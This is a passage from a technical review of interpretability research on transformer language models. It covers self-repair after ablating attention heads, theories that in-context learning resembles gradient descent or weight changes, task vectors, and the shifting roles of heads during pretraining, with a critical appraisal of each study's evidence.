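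In the IOI task, the name movers promote "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress it in response. Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the two heads subtract less from Mary's score, following the same rule as before.

McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the self-repair in this task came from the two heads. If a later component *c* contributes $x_c$ to the preference for the right name in the intact model and $y_c$ after the removal, its share is

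$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers everything downstream of the name movers. The two heads' shares added up to 39%.

Wang and colleagues had noticed that head 10.7's contribution became positive after the removal. A loss of opposition alone could raise it only to zero. The head may have begun to suppress "John" more than "Mary", which would count as support for "Mary" because the measure is the difference between the two.

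The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, according to McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it. Their own contribution does move towards the missing function, as the takeover claim requires. But a fixed rule such as "copy the name unless an earlier head has already done so" could also produce this change.

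It is unclear how these heads detect that the name is still missing. McDougall and colleagues removed the part that directly promotes "Mary" from the change in the name movers' output before it reached the later heads' queries. This made little difference to most backup heads, so they must be responding to something else in the name movers' output.

Copy suppression itself can also make a head contribute more after another head is removed. Removing head 10.7 often made head 11.10 suppress the predicted token more strongly, because 10.7 no longer weakened the prediction first. Head 11.10 was applying its usual rule to a stronger signal, but someone who saw only the increase might conclude that it had taken over from 10.7.

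### Separating release from backup

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different kinds of compensation on the same task in several models. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and broke down the result as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

*D* is the direct contribution removed, and *H* is the resulting harm to the output. *R* is the reduction in opposition from copy-suppression heads, *B* is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and *N* is the effect of the final normalisation.

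After the ten most important retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the lost preference for the right name. About a third of this, 0.32 logits, came from weaker copy suppression, which had lowered the preference by 0.41 logits before the ablation and lowered it by only 0.09 afterwards. The other heads and feed-forward layers supplied 0.51 logits, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The share from copy suppression is close to the 39% that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

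The 0.51 includes contributions from feed-forward layers, which may also have been opposing the retrieval heads, and from any retrieval heads left after the ablation, so it doesn't measure takeover alone.

To test whether the later heads' response protected the answer, Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding the heads that had responded most at their original outputs. In Pythia-410M, the ablation removed 0.80 logits of direct contribution, yet the preference for the right name rose by 0.07. With the responding heads held fixed, the preference fell by 0.08. With the copy-suppression heads held fixed as well, it fell by 0.73, so the two groups together had compensated for nearly the whole loss.

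In Pythia-12B, the largest model in the suite, similar damage removed 0.85 logits but lowered the preference by 0.58. Holding the responding heads fixed increased this drop to 0.88, although the measured contributions of all the eligible heads had risen by a net total of only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads' changes may cancel out others' in the total, but they have not tested this. The positive response was also spread across more heads, with 34 needed to cover 90% of it, compared with one in Pythia-1B.

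Larger models generally compensated for less of the loss. When Gupta and colleagues compared models at an equal loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M offset slightly more than the full loss, while in Pythia-12B about 0.38 logits of it still reached the output. One reason is that the copy-suppression heads compensate by subtracting less, and in the intact models they subtracted about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B.

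Other heads can compensate even when a head is only degraded, not deleted. Gupta and colleagues also rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to four bits, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the preference for the right name fell by only 0.54. Lin and colleagues' masking experiment showed that other heads can respond without producing a recovery.

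### The Hydra effect in factual recall

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a larger model than GPT-2 small and on a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They resample-ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original top answer.

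In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They also found that several late feed-forward layers lowered the top answer's score in the intact model, which they call "erasure", and that these layers lowered it less after the ablation.

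Two extreme cases from their paper show why both can hide a component's importance. Suppose a component writes *x*, which normally equals *u*, and a later component responds with *f*, so that the output is $y = x + f$. Then compare

$$\text{erasure: } f = -x \qquad\qquad \text{self-repair: } f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Setting *x*, what the first component writes, to zero doesn't change the output under either erasure or self-repair. In erasure, the later component cancels whatever the first one writes, so the output is always 0. Only self-repair is takeover, because the later component supplies the answer *u* when the first one doesn't, which keeps the output at *u*.

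To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect (DE) across all later layers:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later attention}} \Delta \text{DE} \;+ \sum_{\text{later feed-forward}} \Delta \text{DE}$$

For attention layers in the middle of the network, the two sums together restored about 70% of the lost score. Changes in attention contributed more when the ablated layer was early, and reduced erasure contributed more when it was late.

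The study found the closest relationship at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and ablated networks. This figure measures how closely the response followed the size of the loss, not how much of the loss it restored. If later layers always made up exactly a tenth of the loss, the relationship would be perfect but the repair would be only 10%. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from feed-forward layers erasing less than they did in the intact network, so the result provides little evidence that attention layers take over from one another.

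The growth in layer 20 is better evidence of takeover, but the researchers examined only whole layers. They didn't establish which heads accounted for the growth or whether the same ones responded on every prompt. They didn't test whether layer 20 also replaced information that the damaged layer would have supplied to later components.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow tests, and deleting a whole attention layer is drastic. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed one head at a time while models read ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between the measured change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

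$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits to the correct token, and removing it lowers the token's logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call a negative value "downstream breakage", because later components add less to the correct token's logit without the head.

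Researchers resample-ablated each head in Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of the Pile, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. On average, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers. Most heads contribute strongly to only a few tokens, so they often looked at the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was greatest.

Repair varies a great deal around these averages. In Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted the direct effect of each of four selected heads against the loss from removing it, for 5,000 individual tokens. For two of the heads, direct effect and loss had no clear relationship. On some tokens there was hardly any repair, while on others the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

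If each head had a dedicated spare, we would expect repair to follow the loss more closely than this. The variation suggests that several processes are involved, and Rushing and Nanda identified two that don't require a spare.

### Erasure neurons

Some of the feed-forward erasure that McGrath and colleagues found comes from individual neurons. If a head adds *x* to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, together they add 0.3*x*. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, this is 0.7*x* of self-repair, even though the neuron has only stopped subtracting.

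Rushing and Nanda looked for this pattern in the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M after removing head 10.11. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit had risen most. Most of these neurons had been lowering that logit before the removal and lowered it less afterwards.

A few neurons could provide much of the compensation. When the researchers removed a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 often made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. This happened on over 40% of the tokens where the head contributed most. However, singling out the neurons whose contributions rose most exaggerates their share of the net repair, since other neurons' contributions fell. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in such a layer changed noticeably, and that these changes largely cancelled out.

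The neurons that contributed most to the repair also differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Even a neuron that accounted for much of the repair on one token did not regularly compensate for the missing head.

### Repair through normalisation

The final normalisation can cause self-repair even if no later head or neuron changes. It divides the residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's norm. An ablation often reduces this norm, because a head tends to write in the same direction as other components. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

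If $S$ is the scaling factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor afterwards, removing a head with no attention or feed-forward layers after it changes the correct token's logit by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the gain from scaling up the token's original logit. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, scaled up by the same factor.

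As an invented example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, measured from the average over the vocabulary. The head supplied 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The change in the logit is

$$0.02 \times 15 + 1.02 \times (-0.5) = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$$

The head's direct effect was 0.5, but the logit has fallen by only 0.21, which counts as 0.29 of self-repair.

Much of this benefit disappears when the correct token has a close rival. Suppose the rival has a logit of 13, none of which came from the head. The rescaling raises it to 13.26, while the correct token falls to 14.79. The correct token's lead shrinks from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.5 without the rescaling. The rescaling therefore repairs the correct token's logit by 0.29 but its lead by only 0.03.

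Rescaling has a larger effect when two tokens' logits are far apart. Rushing and Nanda point out that rescaling by a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 logits to a 10-logit difference. This may help to explain why normalisation played a small part in Gupta and colleagues' study, which measured the difference between the logits of two names. In GPT-2 XL, normalisation never contributed more than 0.21 logits of repair.

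The type of ablation also matters. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of them with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been adding to it.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair, but they advise against treating the figure as precise. For each head, they took the tokens where its direct effect was greatest and divided the repair from normalisation by that direct effect. Before averaging, they set negative percentages to 0 and those above 100 to 100, which can change the result a lot. For example, −100% and 100% average 0%, but after this adjustment they average 50%.

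The calculation also gives normalisation's repair as a share of the head's direct effect, not of the total self-repair. In the invented example, normalisation repairs 58% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the self-repair. The result does show that some self-repair is a by-product of arithmetic that applies to the whole stream.

### Why models compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2's backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model trained this way would benefit from having other components ready to do the work of those switched off. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this explanation, because their Chinchilla model compensated despite being trained without dropout. Their result shows that compensation can arise without dropout, but it doesn't rule out that dropout strengthened compensation in GPT-2.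 Testing that would require models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

Compensation in models trained without dropout is puzzling, since it protects them from damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself might occasionally break components, and that this "natural dropout" would favour networks that keep working when a component fails. They describe the idea as conjecture and offer no direct evidence for it.

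Some compensation may not have developed to make the model robust. Repair through normalisation follows from the network's design, and counterweights may be useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The head may have formed to prevent overconfidence or to stop earlier layers from copying words too readily, and they don't claim to know which. Either way, its opposition would weaken after a name mover was removed, even if the model had gained nothing from being able to repair itself.

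Gupta and colleagues propose a related explanation for the difference between small and large models. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. In the two largest, it was highest at the output. Smaller models may therefore need more suppression to correct an excess that doesn't occur in larger ones. In the models they examined during training, suppression and the excess broadly rose and fell together. This fits the explanation, but they didn't intervene on either, and the size of the excess depended on how they read predictions from the middle layers.

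Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream holds a draft answer and each layer reduces its remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the task is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task instead. This resembles the earlier example of layers that each close half of the remaining gap.

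The backup heads fit this account fairly well. On a broader range of text, some of them move names even with every component intact. They also began to move names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. "Backup" may therefore describe how these heads behave on IOI prompts, where the name movers have usually moved the name already. The second experiment is less independent of the removal experiments than it sounds, though, because it is equivalent to deleting every component between the two groups of heads.

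Rushing and Nanda also added a head's output back into the stream that the head reads. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as one would expect if its output included a signal that the task was done. But other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

It also doesn't seem to apply to every task. Some tasks depend on specialised heads, such as the inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, working in a particular order, and it is hard to see how each layer could repeat what they do. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that models don't compensate for the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token. But some models do compensate for the loss of induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of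 several models, and describes GPT-2 medium and large as extreme cases of compensation.

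## The theory that context acts like a change of weights

The strongest theoretical case for repurposing comes from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A model that reads "sea → mer, dog → chien, bread →" may continue with "pain" without any change to its weights. Training teaches a task by changing weights, so several researchers have proposed that a prompt has an equivalent effect. They first made this argument about attention and later extended it to feed-forward layers, which would behave as if they had new weights for each prompt, or even each token.

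In-context learning may involve little learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which examples with random labels worked almost as well as correctly labeled ones. This suggests that the examples mainly help the model retrieve something it learned in training. But other researchers later found that larger models start to learn from examples with switched labels.

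### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can make the same prediction as a model updated by one such step, without changing its own weights.

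Their prompts contain $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from an unknown linear rule, followed by a new input $x$. Suppose we fit the model $y = Wx$ to the pairs, starting from $W = 0$ and using squared error. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad\text{so the prediction is}\qquad \Delta W\, x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

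The second sum is also what an attention head without a softmax would compute if $x$ were its query, the $x_i$ its keys and the $y_i$ its values. In a standard head, the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Attention without this step is called linear attention.

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, one step of gradient descent raises the slope from 0 to 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so it predicts 2 × 3 = 6. The head stores no slope, but it gets the same answer by multiplying each value by its score, which gives 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6.

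This shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems and found that it learned almost exactly these weights. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step, and it failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. After correcting for scale, they could average the trained weights with the constructed ones without increasing the error. This is good evidence that the layer uses the same algorithm, since averaging the weights of two different algorithms would probably increase the error.

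The match weakens as the models become more realistic. Models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The researchers could match them only with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, with settings tuned to fit. Adding softmax and LayerNorm made the agreement worse. Von Oswald and colleagues say that their findings are limited to small transformers and simple regression problems. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, adds that when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, this construction performs gradient descent on a stream of examples with steps that never shrink, so it may not reach the best solution.

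Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to language models. They dropped the softmax from the formula for a head and separated the tokens of the examples from those of the question. If token *i* has key $k_i$ and value $v_i$, the output for query $q$ becomes

$$\Big(\sum_{\text{question}} v_i k_i^{\top} + \sum_{\text{examples}} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q = (W_0 + \Delta W)\, q$$

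Dai and colleagues treat $W_0$ as the initial weights and $\Delta W$ as an update that the model derives from the examples. But the model builds both from the prompt, so neither is a stored weight. $\Delta W$ also does not seem to be a gradient. In gradient descent, the update depends on the error in the current prediction, whereas $\Delta W$ consists of ordinary values and keys. Any linear attention layer has this form, whether or not it is learning anything. The formula is a way of describing attention, like Giunti and Garavaglia's proposal to treat keys and values as matrices that the model builds from the prompt.

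The experiments are more informative because their results could have contradicted the theory. They compared putting examples in the prompt with actually fine-tuning on the same examples, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six classification tasks. The fine-tuning changed only the weights that produce keys and values. Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.

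These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because in-context learning answered 76% of all questions correctly in the smaller model, averaged over the tasks, and so would have answered most of any subset correctly. Fine-tuning reached 64%, compared with 55% for the model with neither. Dai and colleagues also compared how the two methods changed the attention layers' outputs. The average cosine similarity between the changes was 0.19 in one model and 0.23 in the other, compared with about zero for random changes. The two methods' changes were therefore more similar than chance would predict, but still far from aligned, since a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees.

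### Pretrained models and gradient descent

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that researchers had conflated two hypotheses. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that this holds for the weights that ordinary training on text produces. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction supports the first, but their trained models don't settle the second, because they were trained on the same kind of regression problem they were tested on.

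One of Shen and colleagues' weaker arguments is that real key and query matrices contain too few zeros to match the construction. They calculate that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the constructed matrices would have to be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA-7B's real matrices contain far fewer values near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues point out that only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction, and two matrices full of non-zero numbers can have a product that is mostly zeros. The real matrices could therefore look quite different from the constructed ones and still do the same thing.

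A better test is to change the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order doesn't matter. If in-context learning were equivalent, the order of examples in the prompt wouldn't matter either. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders and found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to order. This rules out equivalence with whole-batch gradient descent, but not with every gradient method. Dai and colleagues, for example, had fine-tuned on one example at a time, and the result of doing so can depend on order.

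Shen and colleagues also compared the two methods directly on several datasets, varying the number of examples and whether they fine-tuned the whole model or parts of it. The methods differed in performance and in how they changed the models' output probabilities. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis, which seems fair because no finite set of comparisons can rule out every possible choice of weights to update and loss to minimise.

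Another way to test the theory is to add real gradient descent and see whether it helps. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that updating the weights of models with ordinary softmax attention as they worked through a document reduced their prediction loss by 5–20%. The updated models also did better than models that simply had the full text in their context. If reading the text already had the effect of gradient descent on it, the updates should have added much less.

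In hybrid models with linear attention, the gain was under 1%. According to the paper, the gain was small because these models' running state already does the adapting. That would fit the theory rather well, since the gradient-descent constructions work best for linear attention. However, all the experiments used the same update method, which may have suited the hybrid models less.

### The rank-one identity

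Dherin and colleagues argue that context reconfigures a feed-forward layer, which the work on attention doesn't show. They use an identity that is exact and doesn't require linear attention. It concerns the layer's first weight matrix, $W$, whose rows are the neurons' keys, meaning the patterns they respond to.

Let $a$ be the attention layer's output at the current token when the model sees that token alone, and $a_C$ its output when the model also sees the context. The first step of the feed-forward layer is to multiply its input by $W$. We want a change $\Delta W$ that gives the layer the same result without the context as the original weights give with it:

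$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \Delta W\, a = W(a_C - a)$$

One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

because multiplying it by $a$ gives $a^{\top}a = \lVert a \rVert^2$ on top, which cancels the denominator. The matrix is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. After this first step, everything else in the layer proceeds as before, so the output is the same too.

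The theorem in *Learning without training* requires only that $a$ is not zero. Many other changes to $W$ would also work, but the theorem's change is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It doesn't affect the layer's response to any vector at right angles to $a$. The theorem also covers removing only part of the context, such as the worked examples.

Consider a layer with two neurons, whose keys are (1, 0) and (1, 2). At some token, the attention output would be $a$ = (1, 1) without the context and is $a_C$ = (3, 1) with it. Then

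$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the context and the original keys, the neurons' inputs are 3 and 5. Without the context but with the new keys (2, 1) and (2, 3), they are again 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 3 = 5. If we took the new keys literally, both neurons would now respond to different patterns, which would be a very direct case of repurposing.

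At the next token, suppose the attention output is (1, −1) without the context and (3, −1) with it. The original weights turn (3, −1) into 3 and 1. The changed weights from the previous token turn (1, −1) into 1 and −1, which is what the original weights give without the context. To get 3 and 1 from (1, −1), we need another pair of keys, (2, −1) and (2, 1).

Yet the context added the same vector, (2, 0), to the layer's input at both tokens. The second neuron's key seems to change from (1, 2) to (2, 3) and then to (2, 1) only because we described an addition to the input as a change to the weights. We could equally describe it as a change to the neurons' biases, the constants added to their inputs, since adding 2 to each bias gives the right result at both tokens.

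### Why an exact identity is weak evidence

In almost any calculation, a change of input can be redescribed as a change of weights. If a machine multiplies its input by 5, changing the input from 2 to 4 gives the same result as keeping the input at 2 and changing the 5 to a 10, but changing the input doesn't alter the machine. The proof in *Learning without training* also doesn't depend on training, so the identity holds just as well for a network with random weights and gibberish as input. We therefore can't use it to determine whether a model has learned something from its prompt.

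In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the attention layer's output past the feed-forward layer. Changing $W$ doesn't restore this part of the context's effect, so Dherin and colleagues also change the constant that the feed-forward layer adds to the stream, by exactly $a_C - a$. The feed-forward layer then adds the difference that the context makes to the attention layer's output. The attention heads produce this difference in the real model, so this part of the proposed change doesn't describe the feed-forward layer's own computation.

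Later extensions generalize the result without changing this. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) uses a more accurate model of a transformer block to prove a version for every token position and every layer, with a separate update for each position. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers mixture-of-experts models and models such as Gemma and Llama, which have no suitable constants to change.

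Goldwaser and colleagues also tested their version on Gemma 3 1B. They prompted it for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. A second copy of the model, with no access to the prompt or its own earlier output, received a new set of weight changes before each token. With high-precision arithmetic, the copy produced the same token as the original every time. With lower-precision arithmetic, the two matched 87.5% of the time, and a more stable method of calculating the changes raised this to 100%.

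The test confirms the algebra and shows that one can carry it out on a real model, but it couldn't have refuted the theory. To calculate the changes for each token, the procedure runs the original model with the full context and records the output of every layer. It then solves for weights that reproduce those outputs, so the copy has to agree with the original apart from rounding errors.

The procedure also cannot show which feed-forward layers the context has reconfigured, because the experimenter chooses which layers receive the weight changes. Goldwaser and colleagues note that the last layer alone could in theory carry the context's entire effect. They spread the effect over all the layers because this keeps each change small and works better numerically.

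They state that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer really runs such a learning algorithm, but they take it to support the view that a model "effectively reconfigures its functional form for each successive prediction". That doesn't follow. The implied weight changes differ from token to token whenever the inputs do, even if a feed-forward layer applies one rule throughout a long answer. The different weights implied at every step are therefore not evidence of shift during generation.

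The claim that the implied changes amount to gradient descent has a similar weakness. Dherin and colleagues feed in the context one token at a time and write the change in $W$ at each step as a gradient step on a loss $\operatorname{trace}(\Delta^{\top} W)$. The gradient of this loss is $\Delta$, which they define as the change itself, up to sign and scale, so any sequence of matrices would count as gradient descent in this sense. The loss also does not measure whether the model's answers are right.

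Dherin and colleagues went beyond algebra by comparing the implied weight change with real training. Using a one-layer transformer and two-dimensional regression problems, they calculated the implied change for each prompt length and also fine-tuned the same weights on the same examples. The two methods reduced the error in similar ways, and the two changes pointed in similar directions, which the identity does not guarantee. But this result comes from a tiny model that had trained on such problems, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest caution about extending it to language models.

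A theory of reconfigured weights would also be more convincing if one change could reproduce the effect of the context at many tokens. Dherin and colleagues calculated the exact changes for up to 100 inputs with the same context, then found the single matrix that fitted them best. As the number of inputs grew, this matrix worked better on new inputs. Unlike the exact changes, it could have failed, because it has to generalise. Success shows that a fixed change of weights can imitate the context, but not that the context works that way inside the model. This experiment, too, covered only regression with a single layer.

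### Task vectors and function vectors

Research on task vectors explains more concretely how examples in a prompt can change what the same layers do. The term originally meant the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson extended it in 2023 to a vector in the residual stream. According to Dherin and colleagues' description of that work, the model condenses the examples in a prompt into a vector that represents the rule behind them. Adding this vector while the model processes a new input without examples produces much the same output as including the examples would.

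For instance, an experimenter might take the vector from a prompt with several pairs of opposites and add it while the model reads only "wet →". If the model then answers "dry", the vector has supplied the task, since it came from a prompt that didn't contain the word "wet". Goldwaser and colleagues' weight changes are never tested this way, because the procedure calculates them from the same run they have to reproduce.

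Todd, Li and colleagues, also in 2023, traced such signals to particular attention heads. They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a component, and intervened on the outputs of individual heads. They then built "function vectors" from the outputs of the heads that mattered, and these vectors could trigger a task even in contexts unlike the original examples. Dherin and colleagues report that function vectors are distinct from simple semantic offsets, such as a fixed shift from any word to its opposite. If so, the vector doesn't contain the answer, and later layers must compute it from the vector and the new input.

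Of the four claims, this evidence best supports multiple use, more for the later layers than for the heads. A head that writes one vector for opposites and another for translation could have the single job of signalling which task the examples show. The later layers then produce an opposite in one case and a French word in the other. But different parts of those layers might respond to each vector, in which case every part could have just one job. To establish that a component has multiple uses, one would have to show that the same neurons or heads help produce the output in both cases.

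There is also some weak evidence here that functions are spread across components, because several heads contribute to one function vector. It isn't evidence that components take over each other's functions, since none was damaged and replaced. It also doesn't show that roles shift during generation, which would require different heads to supply the same vector at different tokens.

Dherin and colleagues see task vectors as another form of the implied weight change, since adding a vector to the residual stream has the same effect as changing the constant term in a feed-forward layer's output. The algebra is correct, but the task-vector experiments can be understood without describing the vector as a weight change. Researchers identify a signal, move it to another prompt and observe what later components do with it, while the stored weights stay unchanged.

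Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, play a major part in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in models that included GPT-2 and seven sizes of Pythia, and concluded that the two are distinct but correlated mechanisms. Given this correlation, some heads may both copy patterns and signal tasks. Testing whether such a head has two separate functions would require disabling each behaviour separately and checking whether the other survives.

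## Changes of role when the weights do change

Training can give a component a new rule, which ordinary generation cannot do. Researchers have observed heads and neurons gaining and losing roles during pretraining, after damage, and during later training for reasoning. Some call these changes "repurposing" or "neuroplasticity", which makes the changes easy to confuse with those during inference.

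### Heads that change jobs during pretraining

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, scoring heads at each checkpoint on behaviours such as copying names. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped behaving like one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, as head 11.0 gained more of it.

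The model's method for the indirect-object task stayed the same through these changes. For each step of the circuit, Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of ablating the heads with the relevant role to the effect of ablating everything that could influence that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the first effect was generally more than 50% of the second, and it was more than 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads. The researchers selected the heads separately at each checkpoint, so this result shows that the roles persisted even when different heads filled them.

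The exchange between heads 5.9 and 11.0 looks like one head taking over the other's role, but the only evidence is that they changed at the same time. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may have helped keep performance stable, but they do not identify the mechanism.

Head 4.6 has the same place in the network after 4 billion training tokens as after 30 billion, but different weights. The change in its role shows that a head's position doesn't determine its job, but not that either version changed jobs while processing a text. A description of a head in a finished model therefore applies to one set of weights and may be wrong for the next release, even if both versions solve the task in the same way.

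Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, classified components by when they contribute, not by what they do. They examined OLMo-7B at 40 points between 20 and 838 billion tokens of training, and again at the end of training, after 2.7 trillion. Their prompts stated 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". For each token, they worked backwards from the output and built a circuit from the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. A component's score was the share of tokens whose circuits included it. Each head received the first role in the table for which its score was above 10%.

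| Role | Tokens that count towards the score | Heads early in training | Heads late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | The whole sentence | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | The subject and the answer | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | Answers to one kind of question, such as capitals | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | The answer to one particular fact | 11 | 99 |
| Deactivated | None of the above | 911 | 601 |

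(The figures for entity and deactivated heads follow from the totals that Hakimi and colleagues report.)

From one snapshot to the next, 95% of general heads kept their role, but only 48% of fact-answer heads did. Of the fact-answer heads, 29% became deactivated and 21% became relation-answer heads. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that the model repurposes some heads once it can answer reliably.

These switches can reflect very small changes. The dataset has 19 capitals. If each answer is one token, a head that contributes to one capital scores 5% for the relation and counts as a fact-answer head. If it contributes to a second capital, it scores 10.5% and becomes a relation-answer head, though it may be doing exactly what it did before. The researchers did not ablate any heads, so they tracked estimated contributions without testing whether the model's answers depended on those heads.

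They report an overlap of only 0.2 between the fact-answer heads in the final model and those in the last snapshot before it. But that snapshot came at 838 billion tokens, less than a third of the way through training.

Feed-forward layers seemed steadier. All 32 contributed throughout, mostly in the general role. Many moved to the relation-answer role when accuracy passed 80%, but they rarely stayed there. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this stability may partly reflect their method. They used a threshold of 90% for these layers instead of 10%, and a unit that combines thousands of neurons is likely to look general whatever its individual neurons do.

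### Measuring specialisation

A head's weights can provide a measure of specialisation that doesn't depend on a list of roles. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, hold the rest of the model fixed and ask how precisely one head's weights must be set. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings that change the prediction loss by less than $t$. The coefficient is

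$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

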